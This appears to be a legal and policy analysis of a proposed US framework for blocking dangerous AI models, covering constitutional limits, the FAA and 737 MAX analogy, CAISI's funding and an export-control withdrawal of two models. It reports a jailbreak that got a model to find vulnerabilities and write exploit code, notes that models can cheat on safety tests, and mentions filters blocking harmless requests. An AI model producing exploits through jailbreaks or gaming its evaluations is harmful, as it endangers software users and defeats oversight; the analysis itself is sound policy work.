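The agency would have indirect options. It could show the results to the evaluator and hope for a revised review. It could also give them to the developer, whose next risk report has to present a representative picture of what the company knows about its models. Omitting the results might count as a materially misleading statement, but the next report could be almost six months away. Or the agency could argue that the evaluator lacked the qualifications, time or access to do a proper job. Missing the danger would be some evidence of this,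 but competent evaluators with full access will also miss things.

There are still good reasons to confine the agency. An agency that can act on its own judgment can also act on a political grudge, particularly if the president controls it. In 2024 Anthropic objected to giving officials with no experience of frontier models the power to act on their own predictions. But confining the agency only partly protects against a grudge, because it would still judge whether evaluators are qualified and disinterested. Under one of Anthropic's options, it would do so just by reviewing their qualifications case by case. Hostile officials could then hold back the next model of a company they disliked by rejecting its evaluator, even though honest officials couldn't act on strong test results. Licensing evaluators in advance would solve much of this problem, because an agency couldn't easily call an evaluator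 unqualified after licensing it.

Limiting the agency's discretion is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's hope that a government agency will eventually do the evaluations. If a government laboratory were the official evaluator, its finding of a significant risk would be a violation, and the agency could act on it. The limits would then provide little protection unless a separate body imposed the remedies. A compromise might be to let the agency order a second independent evaluation when its own testers find something serious. Outside evaluators would still judge the danger, and the delay might be weeks rather than half a year.

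### Whether anyone outside must judge a model before release

The framework does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model, and its violation for dangerous models applies only to models "as deployed".

Outside evaluators review periodic risk reports rather than individual releases, so the public could use a new model for about six months before an evaluator publishes a judgment of it. Any lawsuit would start after that.

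The agency might be able to act sooner if the developer admitted to a significant risk in a model's system card. System cards update the risk assessment for each new model, so the admission could count as a violation on the day of release. But a developer that had found a significant risk would probably either withhold the model or describe the risk in milder words.

The ban on further models stops releases in advance, which makes it the closest thing in the text to pre-release approval. However, it applies only to developers already in violation, so a developer with a clean record could release any model it chose. The ban is also based on the earlier failure rather than on what is known about the new model.

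In his essay, Amodei wants the release of unsafe models "blocked or reversed", and he lists "pre-release testing of models" among the policies with common-sense appeal across the political spectrum. The framework would let the government reverse a release, but the government could rarely block one based on evidence about the model itself, because no outsider has to examine the model before it is released.

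Khan describes Anthropic's plan as an FAA-style testing regime and contrasts it with OpenAI's June blueprint, under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. That contrast fits Amodei's essay better than it fits Anthropic's framework, which proposes a stronger power than OpenAI's blueprint but a later test. A law that did what Amodei describes would need both the blocking power and the earlier test. Congress could write such a law by requiring an independent evaluation of any materially more capable model and forbidding release until the evaluator had finished. It would then have to decide what happens when evaluators are slow, which they may well be while there are so few of them.

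Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Politico that barriers to release would not address many of the most worrying risks, which come from how companies use their models internally. She said such barriers would also lengthen the period in which companies have advanced models that independent experts can't examine.

thezvi complains that Anthropic's proposals ignore internal development and deployment entirely. This is too strong, since risk reports have to cover substantially riskier internal models and evaluators' access isn't limited to released ones. But Anthropic doesn't say whether a ban on deployment would stop a company from using a model itself. If it didn't, a developer under a ban could keep using its newest model to automate AI research, which is one of the four risks.

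### Whether blocking a model restrains speech

A developer that received one of these orders would probably argue that the government was censoring it. The First Amendment protects especially strongly against prior restraint, in which the government forbids expression in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Politico raises this problem for pre-approval systems, but it would remain even if the law didn't require approval. An order to withdraw a model forbids all of that model's future output. The ban on further models is even more vulnerable to this challenge. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which a court had shut down a newspaper because of what it had already printed. If models are speech, banning a developer's next model because the developer filed its last risk report late looks uncomfortably similar.

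In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects what AI models produce. One argument is that people have a right to read what a chatbot writes, just as they have a right to read foreign propaganda. Barthold bases this on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The other argument is that a developer's choices of training data, objectives and guardrails resemble a newspaper's editorial decisions. Here Barthold relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned how social media platforms select what users see.

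At least one judge has been unconvinced that a language model's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal district court in Florida refused to dismiss a lawsuit by the mother of a teenager who killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. The company had sought dismissal on free-speech grounds, but the court said it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. The parties later settled.

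Mark and Scher take a position in between. They expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model's help, as well as the training algorithms that researchers write and discuss, but not a model's weights. In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about export licenses for encryption software, courts protected source code that a researcher wanted to publish and teach, but did not extend that protection to object code, the version that only a machine reads. Weights are more like object code, since nobody uses them to explain an idea.

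A recent ruling gives this view some support. In February 2026, a federal appeals court decided *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a challenge to the state's restrictions on sharing code for 3D-printed guns. Judge Krause (2026) wrote that the case "treads fresh ground" on the protection of computer code. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the court accepted that code can be protected speech but held that the company, Defense Distributed, hadn't presented enough facts to show that its own code was expressive. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates needs any further sign of expressiveness.

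If the appeals court's approach stands, an AI developer would have to explain what its model's weights, a file of perhaps trillions of numbers, express. It would have a stronger case defending the model's answers. The government might therefore find it easier to stop a company from publishing weights than to shut down a chatbot. That would be useful, because published weights are harder to withdraw than a chatbot.

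Even if courts treat models as speech, the government could still win. To ban publication outright, it has to show direct, immediate and irreparable damage, the standard associated with the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. In 1979 a district court stopped a magazine from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so higher courts never ruled on it. Mark and Scher pointed out in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI comparable to that of a hydrogen bomb.

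Licensing systems face an easier test. Courts accept them if the law sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, allows judicial review and makes the government justify a refusal. Much of this test comes from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. Mark and Scher think that restrictions on releasing models would fall under it and probably pass. The light version of Anthropic's proposal does fairly well, because the agency has to go to court and prove its case. The strong version does worse, because the developer has to bring the challenge and Anthropic doesn't say who then carries the burden of proof. Neither version sets a deadline for the agency, and "significant risk" is hardly a clear standard without a definition. Congress would be wise to put the definition in the statute, because agencies make rules slowly, which Mark and Scher consider the largest obstacle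 to regulating AI through approvals.

A judge might apply the much stricter Pentagon Papers standard to the court order that makes the light version look fairer, because courts regard injunctions as classic examples of prior restraint.

Courts also ask whether a rule targets the content of speech. If it does, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it rarely manages to do. If it doesn't, the rule needs only a substantial connection to an important interest. Testing a model for instructions on making pathogens looks a lot like testing content. The government's best precedent is probably *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on aiding terrorist groups, even by teaching them peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. Mark and Scher expect this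 reasoning to carry over to biological weapons but worry that some courts will find loss of control too abstract. But tests for loss of control examine a model's conduct, such as whether it seeks power, so courts might apply the easier standard to them. It's hard to say whether that would outweigh the concern about abstractness.

FIRE, a free-speech organization, objects to laws that give developers a reason to suppress lawful outputs or restrict what their models can do. It would rather officials enforce existing laws against people who misuse the technology. The first concern is reasonable, since Claude Fable 5's filters blocked many harmless questions, according to thezvi, and a developer facing a penalty in the hundreds of millions would have even more reason to filter too much. But prosecuting people after the fact is a poor substitute for prevention if the misuse is an engineered pandemic.

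Courts might also strike down the disclosure duties. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state rules forcing AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, with California as an early test case. If courts ruled against a federal law on the same grounds, the agency could no longer treat a missing risk report as a violation and would lose much of the evidence it needs to identify a dangerous model.

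### What hearing a developer would get

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process, which normally means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have decided how much process is due by weighing what the person could lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake that better safeguards would prevent, and the government's interest, including the burden of extra safeguards. A developer could lose billions, and mistakes are fairly likely because the science of evaluation is young, but the government's interest is in preventing mass deaths.

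The light version raises few due process problems because the hearing comes first, but the strong version is riskier. Georgia used to suspend the licenses of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they put up money to cover possible damages, without first considering whether they were at fault. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court required a hearing on fault before the suspension. Mark and Scher infer that the government may have to give an AI company a hearing before terminating its license. But the Court has let officials act first in emergencies, for example to seize diseased food, and Mark and Scher expect it to allow the same for a model that poses an imminent danger. Anthropic's provisional remedy fits this exception well, but an immediate order against a developer whose evaluator lacked qualifications would not.

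Mark and Scher advise legislators to spell out what a developer can expect before, during and after it holds a license, and to let licenses expire so that nobody acquires a permanent right to one. Anthropic's framework doesn't license models, so a developer may deploy a model unless the government blocks it. The developer might therefore have a stronger claim to keep selling the model than it would under an approval system. Blocking a release could also oblige the government to compensate the developer for its investment, a question Mark and Scher raise but leave open.

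### Fines without a jury

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in certain lawsuits over money. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that it barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from imposing penalties for securities fraud through in-house proceedings. The main reason was that civil penalties punish wrongdoing, which was historically a matter for courts with juries. An agency that fined AI developers without going to court could face the same objection. The objection would be strongest against penalties for false statements, because false statements resemble ordinary fraud.

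On 4 June 2026, six days before Amodei published his essay, the Court approved a way for agencies to issue penalties without a jury. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had penalized phone companies, including AT&T for about $57 million, over their handling of customers' location data. As the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains, the Court upheld this system 8–1 because the penalties aren't binding. A company can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department then has to sue and persuade a jury that owes the FCC's findings no deference. Meanwhile, no interest accrues, and the FCC can't use the unpaid penalty against the company in other proceedings.

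Congress could copy this for AI, but it would have to adjust the framework's escalating penalties. If an unpaid order counted as a first offense, the agency would be using that order against the developer before any jury had ruled. To be safe, only violations that the developer had accepted or a court had confirmed should raise the next penalty. For the same reason, the agency probably couldn't block a developer's next model just to collect a disputed fine.

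Blocking a model because it is dangerous raises less concern about the right to a jury trial than imposing a penalty would. Historically, courts without juries issued orders to do something or stop doing it, and a restriction on a model looks more like such an order than like a penalty.

Many statutes let the Justice Department decide whether to sue, and it might turn a case down because it lacks the staff or has other priorities. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can avoid this by letting an agency bring its own lawsuits. That choice would matter even more in the light version of the blocking power, where the agency has to sue for every remedy and could block nothing if the Justice Department declined to file.

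## Which body would hold the power, and how far the aviation model fits

Some public body must first decide that a model is too dangerous to stay on the market, whether the government then has to sue or can issue its own orders. Amodei wants that body to resemble the FAA. The FAA has all the powers he asks for and decades of experience with them, but in at least one case it used them too late.

### How the FAA controls aircraft

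A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner first needs a type certificate, the FAA's finding that the design meets written airworthiness standards. The standards for large passenger jets range from wing strength to aisle width. They also require any failure that would destroy the airplane to be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at about one in a billion per hour of flight. If a design has a feature the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer then shows that the design complies through analysis, ground tests and test flights. It also needs approval for its factory, and each finished airplane needs its own certificate before it can carry passengers.

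The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check all this, so Congress lets it delegate much of the work. Under its main delegation program, manufacturers' employees review designs and test results on the agency's behalf, while the manufacturers continue to pay them.

The FAA keeps its authority after an airplane enters service. If it finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding rule that requires owners to inspect, repair or modify their aircraft by a deadline. It usually asks for public comment first but can skip that step if the danger is urgent. In an emergency, it can ground a whole fleet immediately. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 airplanes the next day.

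Anthropic's framework includes the directive and the grounding order from aviation regulation but not the type certificate, which makes it closer to how the US regulates cars. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if it finds a defect. The agency also crash-tests cars and publishes the results, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts with the voluntary arrangements for AI.

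### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how the aviation system can fail. Boeing applied to amend the original 737's 1967 type certificate instead of applying for a new one, and the FAA approved the MAX in March 2017 after about five years. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and if that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly.

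About 1,500 Boeing employees did checks for the FAA, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Late in development, Boeing let the MCAS software move the tail surface that controls the nose by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know the software had become so powerful, and they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

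On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond if the nose kept dropping but didn't mention MCAS. In December its own analysts estimated that without a fix, the worldwide fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day and the European Union the day after. The FAA followed on 13 March and kept the planes on the ground for 20 months.

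Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and manufacturers may not interfere with those employees' work. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates a safety assessment that relies on those assumptions.

The evaluators in Anthropic's proposal would be more independent than Boeing's delegates because they wouldn't be the developer's employees. But they would still depend on the developer to answer their questions truthfully, as the FAA depended on Boeing. The FAA's delay in the winter of 2018–19 is a more worrying precedent. It had clear legal power to ground the MAX, and there had been one crash and a forecast of more, but it still didn't ground the plane that winter. An AI agency with the same power might hesitate even longer if a model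 had millions of customers and hadn't yet caused any deaths.

### Where AI models differ from aircraft

Aircraft engineers and the FAA agree on the tests before testing begins, but AI developers and governments mostly don't have agreed tests yet. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry. It appeared on 28 October 2026 and covers a danger that isn't among the framework's four. Even with a good benchmark, someone still has to decide what score should keep a model off the market, and "significant risk" is much vaguer than one failure in a billion hours. Unlike aircraft wings, AI models can also cheat on tests, a problem CAISI has written about on its research blog.

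A certified aircraft design stays fixed unless the FAA approves a major change. An AI model can change every week, because the developer may retrain it, adjust its filters or connect it to new tools. Users also change it by adding software that lets it plan and act over long periods. IFP, a think tank, notes that performance increasingly depends on this added software, so evaluators have to experiment to find the most a model can do. An evaluation from March might underestimate the same model in June. Changes can cause trouble in aviation too. The 737 MAX's MCAS software became dangerous through a late revision that the right officials didn't hear about.

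The FAA also has far better accident data than an AI agency would have. Airlines fly millions of flights a year with recorders on board, and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. This data let the FAA estimate the danger of the MAX numerically after one accident. Nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted pandemics. An AI agency would have to act on test results and arguments about what might happen, which are easier for a developer to dispute than crash evidence. The framework's incident reports would help, but the framework doesn't propose an independent body to investigate them.

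Recalls are the one area where AI has an advantage over aviation, at least for models that run on the developer's own servers. The developer can switch off such a model in minutes, while the FAA had to ground 387 MAX jets around the world or persuade other countries to do so. Stolen or openly published weights cannot be recalled, so the case for checking a model before release is stronger in those cases than it is for aircraft.

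Developers replace AI models much faster than manufacturers replace aircraft designs, which may be the hardest difference to handle. Boeing still sells versions of a design from the 1960s, so it can recover the cost of five years of certification over decades. A review that took even one year would be useless for an AI model that its developer planned to replace in six months. Amodei points out that in only four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In the same essay, he complains that drugs take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline and warns that AI will overload it. Yet he also names drugs, along with cars and airplanes, as an analogy for regulating AI.

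The framework calls for reviewing a company's overall risk twice a year instead of certifying each design. The FAA does something similar with airlines, which need an operating certificate and remain under continuous inspection. That part of aviation law is probably a better guide for AI than the type certificate for aircraft designs. A short mandatory test would suit a new model that arrives between reviews better than full certification.

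### What CAISI can do now

CAISI is the obvious candidate for the job. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after President Trump signed an order on 29 September. According to the Commerce Department, the order replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The 2027 budget documents use the center's old name.

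The center has no power to stop a model. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers, help with voluntary standards, and unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security. According to the page, the tests will focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The page doesn't mention loss of control or automated research, which make up half of Anthropic's list.

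As of July, no statute set out CAISI's responsibilities, and no one in the government or at the AI companies was legally required to listen to it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The House Science Committee advanced a bill on 25 June that would write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passes such a bill, a commerce secretary can rewrite CAISI's mandate, as Howard Lutnick did in 2025.

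CAISI tests American models because their developers have agreed to it. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk. It has also renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements include every company that The Next Web expects the framework to cover except Meta. But a developer that expected a bad result could presumably refuse the test.

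The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has since also served as the center's acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the government had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

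Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The halt may have been partial, because the center's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in the middle of that month. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the administration about the reports and argued that the capacity to evaluate frontier AI would only become more critical. A body that might one day judge whether models are safe needs the freedom to publish almost as much as it needs money, because the public can't tell whether it ignored a danger or invented one without seeing what its testers found.

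CAISI is also short of money. Congress appropriated $10 million for it in fiscal year 2026, and IFP also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts the administration's request for 2027 at $27 million, while Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) puts it at $28 million. IFP estimates that the center would need about $26 million for basic evaluations and standards, and $84 million for everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it.

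| Budget for CAISI | Per year |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for 2026 | $10 million |
| Appropriation plus loan, 2026 | about $15 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited center | $26 million |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $27–28 million |
| IFP's estimate for all assigned tasks | $84 million |

ABC News says CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's, while Transformer says the UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The two outlets appear to use different figures for CAISI's budget, $10 million and $15 million respectively, but both comparisons imply a British budget of $80–90 million. In documentation for several of their 2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British testers with finding multiple vulnerabilities and credit CAISI with none.

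IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. The 2027 request would fund 34 new AI positions in the NIST program that includes CAISI. But hiring people may be harder than getting the money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI could use more resources but that testing experts can easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop.

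IFP's $84 million doesn't include any of the regulatory work in Anthropic's framework, such as vetting evaluators, handling incident reports and suing developers. Some of that work would be fairly cheap. Five covered developers would publish ten risk reports a year, each with an outside review, and a few dozen experts could read these closely. Testing costs much more. IFP allots $24.6 million a year to developing evaluations and standards and another $13.7 million to running evaluations and monitoring the field. CAISI could probably supervise private evaluators on roughly the budget requested for 2027. It would need several times as much to replace them, which is what Anthropic ideally wants a government agency to do.

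### Commerce, a new agency or a commission

The best argument for expanding CAISI is speed, because it already has access to models and employs some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. In July its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who previously led alignment research at OpenAI. The best argument against expanding it is its mission. CAISI is supposed to be the industry's main point of contact in government and to protect American technologies from burdensome foreign regulation. The 2027 request justifies its larger budget partly by America's "marketplace dominance". The FAA once had the same problem, with a legal duty to promote aviation as well as to keep it safe. Congress removed the duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a ValuJet crash.

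Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department for this reason, according to Transformer. The Energy Department has national security expertise and supercomputers, which would help with classified testing. Others would keep CAISI at Commerce but outside NIST, as a draft House bill proposed. Anthropic's later draft bill also gives Commerce a role. Moving the center wouldn't change much unless Congress also gave it a safety mission in law.

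A new agency could have that mission from the start, but it would take time to build. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010. Under the framework, evaluators would be at work within six months of enactment, so their first reviews could arrive before the agency had staff to read them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* suggests a federally funded research center sponsored by Commerce. Such centers can usually pay more than the civil service, so one could do the testing while a small agency made the legal decisions. This would also keep the testers separate from the officials under pressure to act on the results.

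An independent commission would have several members, usually from both parties, who vote on each decision. This should make it harder for one official to punish or favor a company, though a commission would also be slower in an emergency. The stronger reason to choose a commission used to be that the president couldn't fire its members over policy, but the Supreme Court has now mostly removed that protection.

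### Regulatory markets

Amodei uses the term "regulatory markets" for private evaluation under government supervision. He takes it from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They proposed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They started from the view that governments lack the knowledge to write good technical rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves aren't accountable to the public.

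In their system, a government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies have to buy regulation from one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and more effective methods, and the government checks their results and can withdraw their licenses. The 2019 paper gave the example of commercial drones whose AI an attacker could fool with manipulated inputs. The government would set the acceptable level of risk rather than write rules for drone software, and the private regulators would work out how to test and monitor the drones.

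In Amodei's much more modest version, private bodies would evaluate models "according to certain standards", and the government would keep the power to block them. This is closer to ordinary licensed auditing than to a market in regulation, and it gives up some of the flexibility that Hadfield and Clark wanted. It is also easier to defend in court than a system in which a private regulator could ban a model on its own authority. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy fund because the FCC kept the final say.

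The usual objection is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Issuers of securities pay the credit rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. An AI evaluator would have perhaps five potential customers, so it could lose a fifth of its business if one left. Anthropic's ideas of random assignment and a common fund would help, and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. But any measure that reduces the companies' choice also makes the system less of a market.

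To prevent leniency, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government judge regulators by their outcomes. That could work for drone accidents but not for catastrophes, which are too rare. Suppose regulators watch five developers for three years and no catastrophe occurs. With 15 developer-years of data, the government could rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual risk above about 18% per developer (because 0.82^15 ≈ 0.05). A regulator that allowed a 5% annual risk of disaster would most likely have the same clean record over those three years as an excellent one. The government would have to inspect the regulators' methods instead, which requires the expertise it was hoping they would provide.

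Paying private regulators for each violation they find doesn't solve this either. Bova and colleagues (2023) modeled such a market with game theory in *Both Eyes Open* and warned that AI companies would adapt to how hard regulators looked, which would discourage regulators from developing better tests. They recommended that governments pay regulators by default and withhold payment only from those that miss unsafe behavior they should have caught. This is a better incentive, but someone in government still has to discover what the regulators missed. So private evaluators could make up for CAISI's staff shortage only if CAISI or another agency is good enough to check a sample of their work.

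### Political favoritism and the power to fire

Amodei says that AI can't safely be left entirely to governments or companies, and he wants legal protection against political favoritism in decisions about models. For most of the past century, Congress's standard protection against such favoritism was an independent commission whose members the president could remove only for serious failings. Nineteen days after he published the essay, the Supreme Court ruled against that arrangement in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

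President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because her service didn't fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court held, six to three, that this limit violated the separation of powers, and it overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the limit. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who use it must answer to the president and be removable at will.

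The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists three activities that the Supreme Court considers executive: making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases within the agency, and suing in federal court on behalf of the United States. Even the light version of Anthropic's blocking power, under which the agency could only sue, is therefore executive. A president could immediately fire an AI commissioner for refusing to sue a rival or insisting on suing a friend.

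The Federal Reserve is an exception. The Court upheld its governors' protection from removal on the same day, by five votes to four, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). But the Court relied on the Fed's distinct historical tradition, which goes back to the early national banks, and an AI agency created in 2027 would have no similar tradition.

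The Court also left room for bodies that exercise no executive power. An agency that only tested models and published the results might therefore be allowed to have leaders protected from removal, while a different agency decided whether to act. This is another good argument for separating testing from enforcement, but a court might still treat the testing as part of enforcing the law if the testers' findings could themselves establish a violation, as they could under Anthropic's framework.

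Congress can also require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority vote. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to block a model and the president's party held three seats, that party would need at least one vote from the other side, which would make it harder to use the commission against a company for political reasons. But the president could fire the other two members, and the remaining three could then not block any model. Dangerous models would get through if developers may release models by default, and all releases would stop if every model needed the commission's approval.

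*Slaughter* leaves the safeguards in Anthropic's framework intact because none of them depends on who can fire the agency's head. Courts could still reject an order that lacked evidence or treated similar models differently. The FAA has never depended on protected leadership either. Its administrator has a five-year term but no legal protection from removal, and detailed technical standards and judicial review are the main constraints on its decisions. Courts could review an AI regulator's decisions right away, but without agreed standards they would have little to judge those decisions against.

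These safeguards work better against an agency that punishes a company than against one that protects it. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. If the president told the agency to leave a friendly developer alone, the developer would have no reason to complain, and its competitors would struggle to get a court to hear their case. Independent evaluators would help somewhat, because the president can't fire them and their published findings would show what the agency had ignored. Congress could also let state attorneys general sue when the agency won't, as several consumer protection laws already do.

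## How the government blocked models without a new law

No US statute gives an agency the job of deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to sell. In June 2026 the government nevertheless used export-control law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, and OpenAI held back a model at the government's request. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any plan to license AI models.

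### The executive order of 2 June

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mostly about defending computer networks against AI-assisted attacks, but one section deals with new models. It has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. It also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the developers of such models. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. Those 30 days come before the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait much longer.

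A May draft allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. The order covers only one of the four risks in Anthropic's framework, offensive cyber operations, and sets no consequence for a bad test result.

It also states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A White House official later described this as a ban on licensing, but it only means that officials can't use this section as their authority for a license requirement. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including export controls. Under a third clause, no one has the right to enforce the order in court, so a developer couldn't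 sue if the government broke the promise of voluntary participation.

Early readers mostly believed the promise. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration still had little desire to regulate the AI industry, a judgment that was out of date within two weeks.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards, for Fable 5. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

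After the government learned of Amazon's report, the administration went through what Tech Policy Press calls a "frenzied process". On Friday 12 June, two days after Amodei's essay, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026).

The letter required Anthropic to get a license before it gave any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this applied anywhere in the world and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. American users could legally have kept their access. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could be sure of complying only by switching off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

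Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic believed the jailbreak was the real cause. The two explanations are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service would want a hacking tool without safeguards. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described the evidence to the company only verbally.

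Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) came out the same day. The company complied but argued that the jailbreak was narrow, that the flaws it exposed were minor, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It said that new releases would essentially stop across the industry if a finding like this justified a recall. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

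Anthropic later supported its position with test results. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the ban and found both extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, the Commerce Department acted because of an apparent failure in safeguards that its own experts thought highly of.

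On 26 June the department let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, after Lutnick determined that appropriate safeguards against diversion were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

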